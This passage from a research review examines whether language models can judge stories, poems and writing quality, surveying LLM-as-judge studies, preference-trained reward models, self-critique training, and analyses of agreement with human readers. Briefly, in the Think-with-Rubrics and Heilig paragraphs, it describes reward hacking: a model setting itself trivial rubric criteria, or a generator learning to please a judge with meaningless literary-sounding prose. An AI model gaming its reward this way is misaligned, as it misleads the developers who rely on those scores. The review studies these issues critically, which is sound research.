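| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

These figures support the arithmetic, but they provide little evidence about readers of fiction. The prompts were general, and Landesberg took the reference scores from an existing dataset instead of asking people. Most of the answers also came from different models or different instructions, which probably made them easier to tell apart than ten stories by one writer. Results were much less encouraging in a small pilot that used four answers from a single model for each of 24 prompts. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with reference scores from GPT-5.2, but the judge picked the best answer only 27% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

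Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised its share of the possible gain from 21% to 61% on the same pairs, though some of them were very easy. But with four answers and a fixed budget, a full set of comparisons did worse than scoring, so a developer would have to test both methods on the task at hand.

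### Judges trained on human choices

The obvious way to raise the correlation is to train the judge on what people choose. Fein and colleagues built LitBench for this purpose from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and vote on them. Raw votes are a poor measure of quality because older stories have had longer to collect them. They therefore paired stories only when the one with more votes had appeared later, and required a vote gap of at least 25%. They also removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023, plus the 2,480 later pairs used for testing.

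An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs agreed with the voters on 78% of the test pairs. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with them on 73%, and small untrained models did only slightly better than chance. Careful filtering mattered more than the amount of data. Reward models trained on much larger but less filtered sets levelled off at 65% and 70%, and one of them mostly picked the longer story.

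*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) objects that judges like LitBench's give a verdict without explaining why one story is better. It presents a method for training story generators with a judge that writes out its evaluation. But explanations can reduce accuracy, which fell to 72% when Fein and colleagues trained judges to reason before choosing.

The LitBench test stories are new to the judge, but they come from the same forum as the training stories, and the same kind of voter rated them. *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training judges with human critiques, also includes LitBench's training pairs in its data and tests on the test pairs, showing the judge each pair in both orders. Good results on such a test show that a judge has learned the forum's taste. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline, which readers of other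 kinds of fiction may value less.

LitBench tested whether its reward model's learned preferences extend to machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers then compared the reward model's highest-rated story with its lowest-rated one. The crowdworkers chose the highest-rated story 57% of the time and the lowest-rated one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

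This positive result is weaker than it looks, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart. If the scores are normally distributed, the two lie about 4.7 standard deviations apart on the reward model's scale. A correlation of only 0.06 between the reward model's scores and a single reader's opinion would then produce the observed split. The correlation with the average opinion of many readers would be higher, at about 0.11 if a single reader's rating has a reliability of 0.3. Keeping the best of 16 drafts would then raise the average opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations. Under the same assumptions, 78% agreement on random pairs would require a correlation of 0.77. These figures are rough, because LitBench's minimum gap in votes makes its pairs easier than random ones, and the link between scores and opinions may be weaker at the extremes than in the middle. Even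 so, much of the judge's skill seems not to have carried over.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on about 100,000 pairs of stories and tested them on a harder task, picking the best of four stories written for the same prompt. The best judge was right 75% of the time, where chance is 25%. The model it was trained from scored 53.5%, and GPT-4o scored 66.3%. However, some of this improvement may come from learning to match other models' choices. Four language models voted on most of the test stories before people checked the result, and people ranked the stories only when the models disagreed strongly. A language model also seems to have labeled more than half of the training pairs.

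In Xia and colleagues' second test, a Llama model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and two human annotators ranked them, with a third settling disagreements. The annotators had ranked the judge's pick below another reward model's pick in fewer than 30% of cases. This shows that the judge was better than its rivals at choosing from one model's drafts, but the best-of-n argument depends on how much better its picks were than a random draft, which this result doesn't show.

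### What professional writers preferred

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* by Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) gives the most direct evidence that selection improves writing. They trained a small model to judge writing, using 1,000 machine-written paragraphs and expert writers' edited versions of them. The model learned to prefer the edited version and to score each paragraph from 1 to 10.

The researchers then used the judge on 100 new drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. For each draft, a model trained to imitate the experts' edits produced 20 revisions, and the judge discarded any it scored below the original. Nine professional writers ranked three texts by overall quality: the original, a random remaining revision and the one the judge scored highest.

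The judge's favourite had an average rank of 1.58, ahead of the random revision at 2.09 and the original at 2.26. The random revision had already passed the judge's first check, so the comparison probably understates what the judge contributed. Larger score differences were also more trustworthy. An individual writer agreed with the judge 55% of the time when two texts scored within half a point of each other, and 80% when they were more than three points apart.

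These were new texts, but they closely resembled the training data. The same judge did less well when Chakrabarty and colleagues tested it on five sets of paired texts. It averaged 74%, against 64% for OpenAI's o3, the best language model in the test that had not been trained for the task. Two of the sets account for the whole lead. In one, every pair sets human writing against machine writing, and a commercial AI detector scored 100%, so a judge can do well there just by detecting which text is machine-written. The other contains held-out pairs from the source of the judge's training data. On the remaining three sets, o3 did as well or better, and on crowd-rated chatbot answers the trained judge scored 51%, which is about chance.

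Xia and colleagues also ran this judge on their best-of-four test, and it scored 24%, again about chance. This may be because it learned to notice clichés and clumsy sentences in single paragraphs, which may not help much with judging the plot of a whole story. So a developer can't assume that a judge that pleases professional editors will also work on another kind of writing.

### Creativity tests and individual taste

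Psychologists have long scored creativity with tests such as the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which assess qualities like originality and flexibility. Scoring the answers takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried to automate it. One method estimates novelty from how far apart words are in meaning, but Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues note in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) that such measures often agree only weakly with experts. Distance in meaning captures novelty at best, since an absurd answer can score as high as a brilliant one.

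Their alternative is to fine-tune a model on experts' verdicts, using a version of the Torrance tests for short stories. For each of 48 stories, three experts answered five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the story's turns were both surprising and appropriate, which gave 720 verdicts. The model had to predict a particular expert's verdict instead of the majority's. This could solve the problem of the horror fans, whose shared taste doesn't show in an average rating.

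The method measures how much an expert's written explanation shifts a model's own verdict, then gives that shift to a second model as a clue. Its predictions correlated with the experts' verdicts at 0.52 to 0.61, depending on model size. GPT-5, given one example from the expert, reached 0.24. But an ordinary classifier without the clue reached 0.44 to 0.60, and beat the method at the two smaller sizes. Most of the advantage over GPT-5 therefore seems to come from training on the experts' verdicts, not from the clue.

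It is hard to tell how well this would work on a new story. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues divided the verdicts into training and test sets, but they don't describe keeping each story's verdicts in the same set. The model may therefore have trained on other verdicts about the stories it was tested on. Their test of generalisation used a new question but the same 48 stories. The formula for the clue also includes the expert's explanation, which nobody would have for a story the expert hasn't read. The personal element is uncertain too, because ten experts took part but the data number them 1 to 3 for each story, so one number may stand for several people.

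### Training on a model's own critique

Some developers now use a model's judgments to train the model itself. A well-known example is Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. Mathematics and programming problems have answers that a computer can check, but a story or a research report does not. For open-ended tasks like these, according to Kimi, the developer's website, the model acts as its own critic. Together with Nain's notes in *Kimi K2*, the site's description gives the following procedure:

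1. The developers fine-tune the model on preference data, some of it public and some their own, so that it can act as a critic.
2. The model writes several answers to each open-ended prompt.
3. As the critic, it compares the answers in pairs against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Human annotators supplied some of these.
4. The critic's preferences serve as the reward for reinforcement learning.
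5. The model also works on tasks with checkable answers, and the developers use the results to keep updating the critic.

The last step addresses the problem that, as the writer changes during training, a fixed critic would face answers less and less like the ones it learned from. The developers hope that practice on checkable tasks will also make the critic better at judging tasks that can't be checked. This may work for faults such as contradictions, but a critic can't learn from mathematics problems whether an ending is moving. Human taste enters through the preference data and the rubrics, and the procedure doesn't test whether readers like the resulting stories.

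*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) goes further by having the model write its own rubric before it answers. The reward depends partly on whether the answer meets that rubric and partly on whether it meets a reference rubric that the model didn't write. The reference rubric is meant to bring the model's own rubrics indirectly into line with an outside standard, so the method still depends on one. When it introduces a third part of the reward, which concerns the format of the output, the paper acknowledges that the model could earn an easy reward by setting itself trivial criteria.

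Other projects train writing models with a separate judge, and often measure success with yet another model. *UniCreative* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for creative writing and validates its reward model partly by agreement with judges such as GPT-4o. *SPARD* (2026) reports creative-writing scores from Claude 3.7 and win rates decided by GPT-4o. It cites a 98.6% correlation between such win rates and human preference rankings, but that figure is for ranking whole models, and Landesberg warns that a judge can rank models well yet choose poorly between two answers to the same prompt. Higher scores in these projects show that another model rates the trained model's writing more highly, which may or may not mean that readers like it more.

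Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, did go back to human raters after training, although their model wrote feedback on stories, not the stories themselves. They first used human ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback to train three scorers, which measured whether feedback addressed the story's biggest problem, was specific to the story and would improve the story if followed. They then trained a language model to raise the average of the three scores.

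Five people with writing or editing experience rated the constructiveness of 600 pieces of feedback on a five-point scale. The average rose from 3.55 before training to 3.69 after it, a small but statistically significant gain. A version trained only on whether the advice would improve the story averaged 4.01. The scorers' correlation with these new ratings was 0.43, slightly above the 0.38 for a panel of prompted language models.

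So training on a learned judgment can produce work that people prefer. But the three scorers gave the two trained versions nearly the same average scores, within 0.01 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1 for all three collections of stories. Human raters saw a difference between the versions more than twice as large as the gain from the original training. The panel of prompted language models did better. When Stahl and colleagues had it compare feedback in pairs, it ranked the version that people preferred above the other on all three collections.

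## The view that models produce what they cannot appreciate

Having a model score its own drafts and keep the best helps only if its scores correlate with readers' opinions. Some researchers doubt that they do. They argue that a model can learn to produce good writing by imitation without learning what makes it good, and that its judgment may be weakest on its own work.

### The Generative AI Paradox

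People usually learn to recognise good work before they can produce it. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that generative models develop differently. Developers train them to reproduce expert work directly, so their ability to produce it may not depend on understanding it. For a task $t$, let $g$ measure how well someone produces answers and $u$ how well they understand answers of that kind. The hypothesis is

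$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t)\;\Longrightarrow\; u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a margin large enough to matter. In words, if a person and a model produce equally good work, the person will understand it considerably better. This is a comparison with people, so a model could fit the hypothesis and still judge better than it writes.

West and colleagues tested understanding in two ways. In the selective tests, models picked the right answer from a list, using 13 language datasets that included dialogues, news summaries and common-sense questions. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was better than people at producing answers but worse at picking the right one. On 7, this was true of both models. GPT-4 always chose the correct summary of a news article when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were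 subtly wrong.

In the interrogative tests, a model answered questions about generated work. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who build a house and spend years "sketching designs", then answered that they had sketched only one design. Models often made such mistakes, and made more of them than people who read the same texts. West and colleagues didn't test how well people answer questions about their own writing, which is the most important comparison here, because they assumed that people would do well.

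The picture tests are weaker evidence about self-assessment, because Midjourney made the pictures and other models judged them. The judges did worse than people, which fits the hypothesis, and one judge's accuracy fell from 100% to about 69% when the wrong pictures were harder to rule out. But models still picked the right picture more often than they produced one.

In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that can answer a question can also mark other models' answers to it. They gave 905 trivia questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM-2 and a small open model, Vicuna. The three larger models then marked the others' answers.

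| Model | Accuracy when answering | Average accuracy when marking | Accuracy of a fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 seem worse at marking answers than at giving them, while PaLM-2 seems slightly better at marking. But the first two columns aren't comparable, because a guess is much more likely to mark a trivia answer correctly than to answer the question correctly. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows roughly what a marker would score by calling all of Vicuna's answers wrong and all the other models' answers right. Only GPT-4 beat that score, and it failed to accept about 7.7% of its own correct answers.

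### Results with newer models

These models are now obsolete, and later tests with right answers give less support to the paradox. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues came close to testing self-assessment in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked models for examples and non-examples of concepts, including literary techniques such as slant rhyme. In a separate query, they asked each model whether its own example fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason before answering, the figures were about 1.5% and 2%. This consistency removes the most striking evidence of a split between making and judging, but it doesn't prove understanding, because a model with a wrong idea of slant rhyme could apply it consistently.

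Models seem to learn to recognise a correct fact before they can supply it themselves. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found this pattern when they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them as training went on. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on real stock prices and basketball scores. But when the researchers changed a fact in the training data, models gave the new answer while accepting both the new and the old one as correct, so they would approve too many answers if used as judges.

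Models that can both interpret and generate pictures mostly answer questions better in words than in pictures. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked such models the same questions in both formats. On world knowledge, an open model called Bagel was right 88% of the time in words and 59% in pictures. On following editing instructions, it scored 59% in words and 76% in pictures. *GIR-Bench* (2025), a similar test, attributes the usual gap to knowledge that models have but fail to use when they generate pictures. Neither test measures self-assessment directly, because answering in words is different from judging a finished picture.

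Skill at producing and skill at judging also rise together across models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models on both, and the rankings correlated at 0.97 for technical prompts and 0.84 for more open-ended ones. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found that models that answer better judge better, with no drop in performance from answering to judging. However, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o's preferences as the standard for both rankings, so a model could rank high on both by resembling GPT-4o. They also discarded over half of the response pairs because GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order was swapped. Many of these pairs were probably close in quality, as a model's drafts of one story often are.

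### Work without right answers

A model can recognise a fact more easily than recall it because it only has to choose between "true" and "false". A puzzle can be hard to solve but easy to check. Neither explanation applies to a story, whose quality no rule can check. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat aesthetic judgment as a separate category. They note that models sometimes prefer a stronger model's output to their own, even though they can't match it.

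Tests with right answers can show that a model is a poor judge of creative work, because stories and poems have features that a judge can get right or wrong. For example, a model that can't tell whether its own lines rhyme can't judge its sonnets well. But passing such a test doesn't show that a model is a good judge, since it may recognize rhymes and still not know whether the sonnet is any good.

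Current models still have trouble with some of these features. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to find expressions in a passage that don't work in context. It graded them by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both incorrect flags and missed expressions. The models scored below 20 on this task but above 40 at finding novel expressions.

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes an experiment by Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man walking in the rain, then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding technical jargon, references to the body and film noir atmosphere. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated the nonsense higher for literary quality, even with reasoning switched on. One highly rated passage included the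 words "Photons whispering prayers".

*What is Good?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It weakened literary passages one feature at a time and measured how the models' scores changed. The models were much more sensitive to structure and voice than to vocabulary alone. Making the voice generic lowered Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by only 0.4, which is at least a plausible difference. But the models' stated reasons didn't always match their scores. This finding and Heilig's can both be true if models lower their scores when good prose gets worse but also reward literary-sounding words that mean nothing. A generator trained to score well with such a judge could learn to write sentences like Heilig's.

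### Shared blind spots

*Fabula* summarises research in which writers complain that machine-written fiction is repetitive, relies on clichés and tropes, lacks subtext and ends predictably with a moral. The argument from shared blind spots is that a model judge will miss these faults. A generator uses a stock phrase because it was common in the training text or because human raters rewarded it. A judge with the same training has learned that the phrase is normal, or even good. Using a different company's model as the judge may not help if both companies trained on similar text and ratings.

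*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) goes further, arguing that when one language model judges another's output, the justification is circular because both work in the same "epistemic space", and that neither improving the model nor calibrating the judge can fix this. The justification may be circular, but the judgments may still be accurate, and researchers can test them independently by comparing them with readers' choices.

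A judge's blind spot also doesn't hurt its choice among works that all have the same fault. If all ten drafts end with a trite moral, a judge that misses the problem overrates them equally and can still pick the best. The blind spot does harm when one draft avoids the moral and gets no credit for it, or when the judge compares the drafts with a human writer's story. It also does harm in training, because the generator never learns to stop writing such endings.

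Nik Khah and Bahreini tested part of the argument by following two families of small models through their training. The models' stories became more predictable. Measured by a model from the other family, surprise per token fell by 7% to 9% in one family and by about 24% in the other. If the models' judgments had changed along with their writing, their preference for predictable stories should have grown too. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained model became even one percentage point more likely to choose the more predictable one, though the data can't rule out a shift of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

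This is evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which the training that narrows a model's writing also narrows its taste to match. But predictability is a crude measure of cliché. When Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce less predictable stories with one of the models, several of the stories contained contradictions, and the researchers preferred the more predictable story in 6 of 8 pairs. The judges also read only the other family's stories, so the study could have missed a model's failure to recognize its own habits.

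Evidence is mixed on whether judges can detect the weaknesses of machine writing. In *SAGE* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), the judge ranked canonical fiction above pulp fiction and pulp above machine-written fiction. The differences were very large for philosophical depth and cultural critique and smaller for emotion. This suggests that the judge can detect at least some weaknesses, although it may have learned the reputations of the canonical works from its training text. By contrast, the judge used by Tutone and colleagues preferred machine writing, and they suggest this is because the judge favours text that resembles its own patterns.

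### Range restriction

A model's scores may correlate poorly with readers' opinions simply because the outputs being scored are similar in quality, an effect statisticians call range restriction. It is easier to rank a masterpiece, a competent story and a mess than to rank three competent stories. If one model's outputs are all of similar quality, any judge's scores will correlate less with readers' opinions on them than on varied work, even if the judge is equally skilled at assessing both.

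Suppose that a judge's score is a story's true quality $V$, by readers' standards, plus an independent error $e$. If their standard deviations are $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_e$, the correlation between score and quality is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_V}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

Now take stories whose quality has a standard deviation of $k\sigma_V$, where $k$ is less than 1, and keep the judge's error the same. Replacing $\sigma_V$ with $k\sigma_V$ and writing $\sigma_e$ in terms of the original $r$ gives the new correlation:

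$$r'=\frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}$$

For a judge with a correlation of 0.6 on varied work, and outputs that vary half as much,

$$r'=\frac{0.5\times0.6}{\sqrt{1-0.36+0.09}}=\frac{0.30}{0.854}\approx0.35$$

If the outputs vary only a quarter as much, the correlation falls to 0.18, even though the judge's errors are the same size in all three cases.

Noise in the readers' ratings makes the measured drop larger. Suppose the average ratings have a reliability of 0.5 on the varied work, so that true quality and noise contribute equally to their variance. When quality varies half as much, its variance falls to a quarter while the noise stays the same, and the reliability drops to 0.2. The observed correlation then falls from 0.42 (0.6 × √0.5) to 0.16 (0.35 × √0.2). A researcher who saw only the 0.16 might well conclude that the model can't judge its own work.

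Sameness explains the low correlation, but it also reduces the benefit of selection, because the judge is less accurate and there is less to gain. With 16 drafts, the judge's expected gain falls from 1.06 to 0.31, measured in standard deviations of the varied work. Even a perfect judge's gain would fall by half, from 1.77 to 0.88.

Landesberg measured a correlation of 0.47 overall and 0.27 within a prompt. The range-restriction formula would produce this drop if quality varied 53% as much within a prompt as it did overall. But Landesberg attributes the higher figure largely to differences between prompts, so the match doesn't show that range restriction caused the drop.

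The assumption of a constant error may also be too pessimistic. A judge that unfairly marks down first-person stories will misjudge how they compare with other stories, but this bias doesn't affect the comparison when every draft is in the first person. When drafts are similar, some of the judge's errors can therefore disappear along with the differences in quality, and the correlation would fall less than the formula predicts.

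### The argument that language models generate kitsch

A critic could accept all of this and say that the drafts don't deserve a careful ranking, because all of them are bad in the same way. Koller (2025), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, argues that machine-made art is kitsch, a term the philosopher Tomas Kulka analysed in the book *Kitsch and Art*. In Kulka's definition, kitsch has three features:

- It depicts something that evokes stock emotions.
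- The audience can recognise the subject instantly.
- It doesn't substantially enrich the audience's associations with that subject.

Koller's example is a 1901 postcard of children having a pillow fight. It is competently made and pleasant to look at, but it adds nothing to what we already feel about childhood. Koller argues that language models tend towards such work because their training makes conventional forms of expression more probable, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards whatever appeals to many people.

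Most of the evidence comes from poetry. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found in an experiment that non-expert readers rated machine-written imitations of famous poets as highly as the real poems, or higher, on 13 qualities (The Decoder, *People prefer AI poetry to Shakespeare when they don't know it's AI*). The researchers thought simpler language might explain this. *GPT Poetry*, a close reading of the same machine-written poems, found almost no original or interesting lines or phrases in them. Heuser (2025), in *Cultural Collapse*, analysed more than 15,000 machine-written poems and found them more formulaic than the poetry of any historical period. These results fit Kulka's description of work that has wide appeal and adds little.

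The definition is hard to apply because kitsch is a controversial concept, as Schmalzried notes in *Kitsch*, and because whether a poem enriches someone's associations depends on what that person has already read. An imitation of Byron that seems stale to a critic may still enrich a teenager's associations. Porter and Machery's experiment also used poems from GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

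*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that many frontier models use constructions that are grammatical but rare in human writing, and that readers find hard to follow. This weakens the claim that their language is conventional, though awkward language can still express a stock emotion. *Fabula* also describes an experiment in which models were fine-tuned on particular writers' works, and readers with creative-writing degrees, judging blind, found that they imitated those writers' styles successfully. That suggests the blandness of general-purpose models comes partly from how developers train them. It doesn't show that the fine-tuned models are original, since a good imitation of a great writer could still be kitsch.

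Even if models generate kitsch, they may still be able to recognise it. The argument applies to judges only if they learned their taste from the same popular ratings. Such a judge could be very good at predicting what most readers like, which would make it reliable for a user who wants to please them. According to Kulka, however, mass appeal isn't aesthetic appeal, so by a critic's standard the judge would be measuring the wrong thing.

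### Human blind spots and possible tests

People have blind spots too. Writers often need an editor to point out their own clichés, and readers' judgments of style depend on more than the words. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, compared 556 people and 13 models as judges of literary passages and found that both favoured work presented as human. The philosopher Henry Shevlin made a similar point about Heilig's experiment, telling reporters that it wasn't clear people were so different. The comparison with people is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that bias alone disqualifies a judge, but a model's weaknesses still matter to a user who wants it to pick the best of ten stories.

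A model's ratings of its own stories could correlate weakly with readers' ratings because the model judges its own work poorly or because the stories differ little in quality. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could have many readers rate two sets of stories, one by many different writers and one by the model, and estimate how much quality varies in each set after correcting for noise in the ratings. Suppose the model's correlation with readers is 0.6 on the varied set and its own stories vary half as much in quality. The smaller variation alone would lower the correlation to about 0.35, so a noise-corrected result near that figure on its own stories would count against the claim that the model is especially bad at judging them. A correlation near zero would support that claim if an unrelated judge, equally good on the varied set, still reached 0.35 on the same stories.

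The test would have to be large. With 50 stories, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.35 runs from about 0.08 to 0.57, even if the readers' ratings contain no noise. With 400 stories, it narrows to about 0.26 to 0.43. The view that models judge well enough to be useful would be wrong about a given model if readers consistently preferred some of its drafts to others but liked the drafts it chose no better than random ones.

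A more direct test would add clichés to good stories, using phrases the model overuses in some copies and equally worn phrases it rarely writes in others. Readers would confirm that both kinds damage the stories equally. If the model lowered its scores only for the phrases it rarely writes, that would be strong evidence of a blind spot for its own clichés. If it lowered them equally for both, the central prediction of the argument from shared training would fail.

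## Whether model scores match readers of stories, poems and ideas

Researchers have directly tested whether models can judge creative work by having people and models rate the same short stories, lines of literary text close to poetry, and research ideas. The reported agreement between people and models ranges from almost none to about the level found between two experts. Much of the difference comes from who the people are and which quality they rate.

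### Two hundred short stories

Tutone and colleagues took 100 stories that people had posted on r/WritingPrompts and had five models write another 100, of 200 to 500 words each, from other prompts on the same forum. They collected 441 sets of ratings from 115 people, who didn't know which stories were machine-written. These readers and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. Three of them show the pattern:

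| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories | Kendall's τ, human stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.31 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | 0.01 |

Readers found the two sets about equally good. Their ratings differed significantly on only two of the eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail), and the machine stories scored higher on both. With eleven tests, the difference in authenticity could easily be chance. The judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities.

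The last column compares the judge's ranking of the human stories with the readers' ranking. τ exceeded 0.30 only for elaboration, and the two rankings were unrelated for surprise. No correlation can be computed for the creativity of the machine stories, because the judge gave them all the same score.

Some of this failure comes from the instructions. The readers' scale ran from "poor" to "excellent", but the judge's instructions defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality. Almost any competent story contains clear evidence of some creativity, so a judge that followed the instructions would give many 5s. Its average was 4.90, so it took off only about ten points in total across the 100 human stories, and the τ of 0.23 depends on the few that it marked down. The judge also saw each story without its prompt, although the definition of usefulness includes whether the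 text fits the request, which helps explain its poor agreement with readers on usefulness.

The human ratings also have weaknesses besides the small number per story. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers. Tutone and colleagues offered every story in English and Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories. Anyone who chose Italian therefore read machine-written sentences even when a person had written the story, which may be one reason the two sets seemed so similar.

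The judge was also a single open model from 2024, and it wrote none of the stories. Tutone and colleagues acknowledge that newer commercial models might behave differently. They showed that a capable model with a plausible prompt can be useless for choosing among machine-written stories.

### Why the judge preferred predictable stories

The judge gave lower scores on all eleven qualities to stories with higher perplexity, meaning those it predicted less well. Its scores fell moderately for originality and novelty as perplexity rose, and weakly for surprise and creativity. Readers' ratings also fell slightly, most of all for effectiveness (ρ = −0.23).

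Tutone and colleagues see this as a conflict between the model's internal uncertainty and its reported surprise. But a story can take a shocking turn in ordinary words. For example, "The letter was from his wife, whom he had buried in March" is easy to predict word by word. Spelling mistakes and clumsy grammar raise perplexity without making a story more original.

Pooling the human and machine stories also affects the result. Machine-written text is usually more predictable, and this judge scored it higher, so low perplexity would go with high scores across the 200 stories even if predictability had no effect on scores within either set. When Tutone and colleagues separated the sets, the correlation stayed negative among the human stories but became very weakly positive among the machine stories. The machine-story result is the relevant one for someone choosing among a model's drafts, and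 it suggests that perplexity is very little help in predicting the judge's scores.

The Creativity Index, which was designed specifically to measure creativity, matched readers' judgments no better. It estimates how much of a text's wording can't be found on the web, and its scores had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings.

The judge's creativity scores also seem to measure something different from readers' scores. Readers who rated a story as creative tended to rate it highly on all ten other qualities, especially novelty, originality, surprise and value. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to elaboration and unrelated to surprise.

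### Experts and lay readers

Human readers, like models, can favor elaborate writing. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas asked 60 people and 60 language models for stories of up to five sentences containing three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, who served as experts, rated the stories blind, as did 96 lay readers from a crowdworking site and three models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4). They also guessed whether a person or a machine had written each story.

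| Raters | Creativity of human stories | Creativity of AI stories | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

Lay readers preferred the machine stories by about as much as the experts preferred the human ones. The models also favored the machine stories, by a larger margin than the lay readers did. In Tutone and colleagues' experiment, the model judge again strongly favored machine stories, while a mixed group of readers favored them only slightly, if at all.

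Ismayilzada and colleagues then tested which measurable features predicted each group's ratings. Experts favoured stories that differed in meaning from others written for the same three words. Lay readers and models rated such stories lower and favoured stories with a larger number of distinct words. The researchers suggest that complicated language looks creative to an untrained eye.

The number of stories each person read may matter just as much. The two experts rated all 431, while a lay reader saw about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the machine stories, and a reader who has seen it twenty times will feel differently about it from one who has seen it once. A model that scores each story separately is in the lay reader's position. If repetition is what put the experts off, showing a model many stories by the same generator at once should bring its ratings closer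 to theirs, which would be easy to test.

The experts' ratings may also reflect a dislike of machine writing, since the experts nearly always recognised it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the lay readers usually recognised it too and still rated it higher.

The apparent agreement between models and lay readers says little about choosing among drafts by one writer. If two groups of raters differ in their average ratings of human and machine stories by $d_1$ and $d_2$, and their ratings have overall standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, then with equal numbers of each kind of story the gaps alone produce a correlation of

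$$r = \frac{d_1 d_2}{4\,s_1 s_2}$$

This holds even if the ratings are unrelated within each kind. In that case, the published averages and spreads give a correlation of about 0.50 between models and lay readers and −0.55 between models and experts.

An earlier experiment, *Art or Artifice?* (2023), recruited people with stronger credentials: creative writing professors, literary agents and students on graduate fiction programmes. It avoided crowdworkers partly because of an estimate that 33% to 46% of them use language models to do their tasks. For each story, the experts answered questions based on the Torrance creativity tests. Three of the paper's five authors, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, later trained a judge on expert edits.

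*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 answered the same questions as the experts, and that their answers had almost no correlation with the experts'. The experts themselves agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These models are several generations old, but GPT-5 had a correlation of only 0.24 on similar questions in the experiment by Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, which is a small improvement given how much more capable it is.

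The survey also reports that models' ratings correlate highly with people's for ranking whole story-writing systems, but only weakly to moderately for single stories. Ranking systems is easier because the errors on individual stories average out.

### Qualities that models judge better and worse

Models agree with people much more when a question has a fairly clear answer. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people and a model labelled 100 stories for features such as genre, tone, completeness and whether the story followed its prompt. The model agreed with the people's combined labels 89.9% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. A developer could safely use such a model to throw out unfinished drafts or stories in the wrong genre.

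Agreement drops when the question is about taste. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rate 200 short literary texts in Persian. Many were a single sentence, such as "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes." People had written half of them and GPT-3.5 the other half. Five annotators rated every text from 1 to 3 on six qualities. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between a model's scores and the annotators' average:

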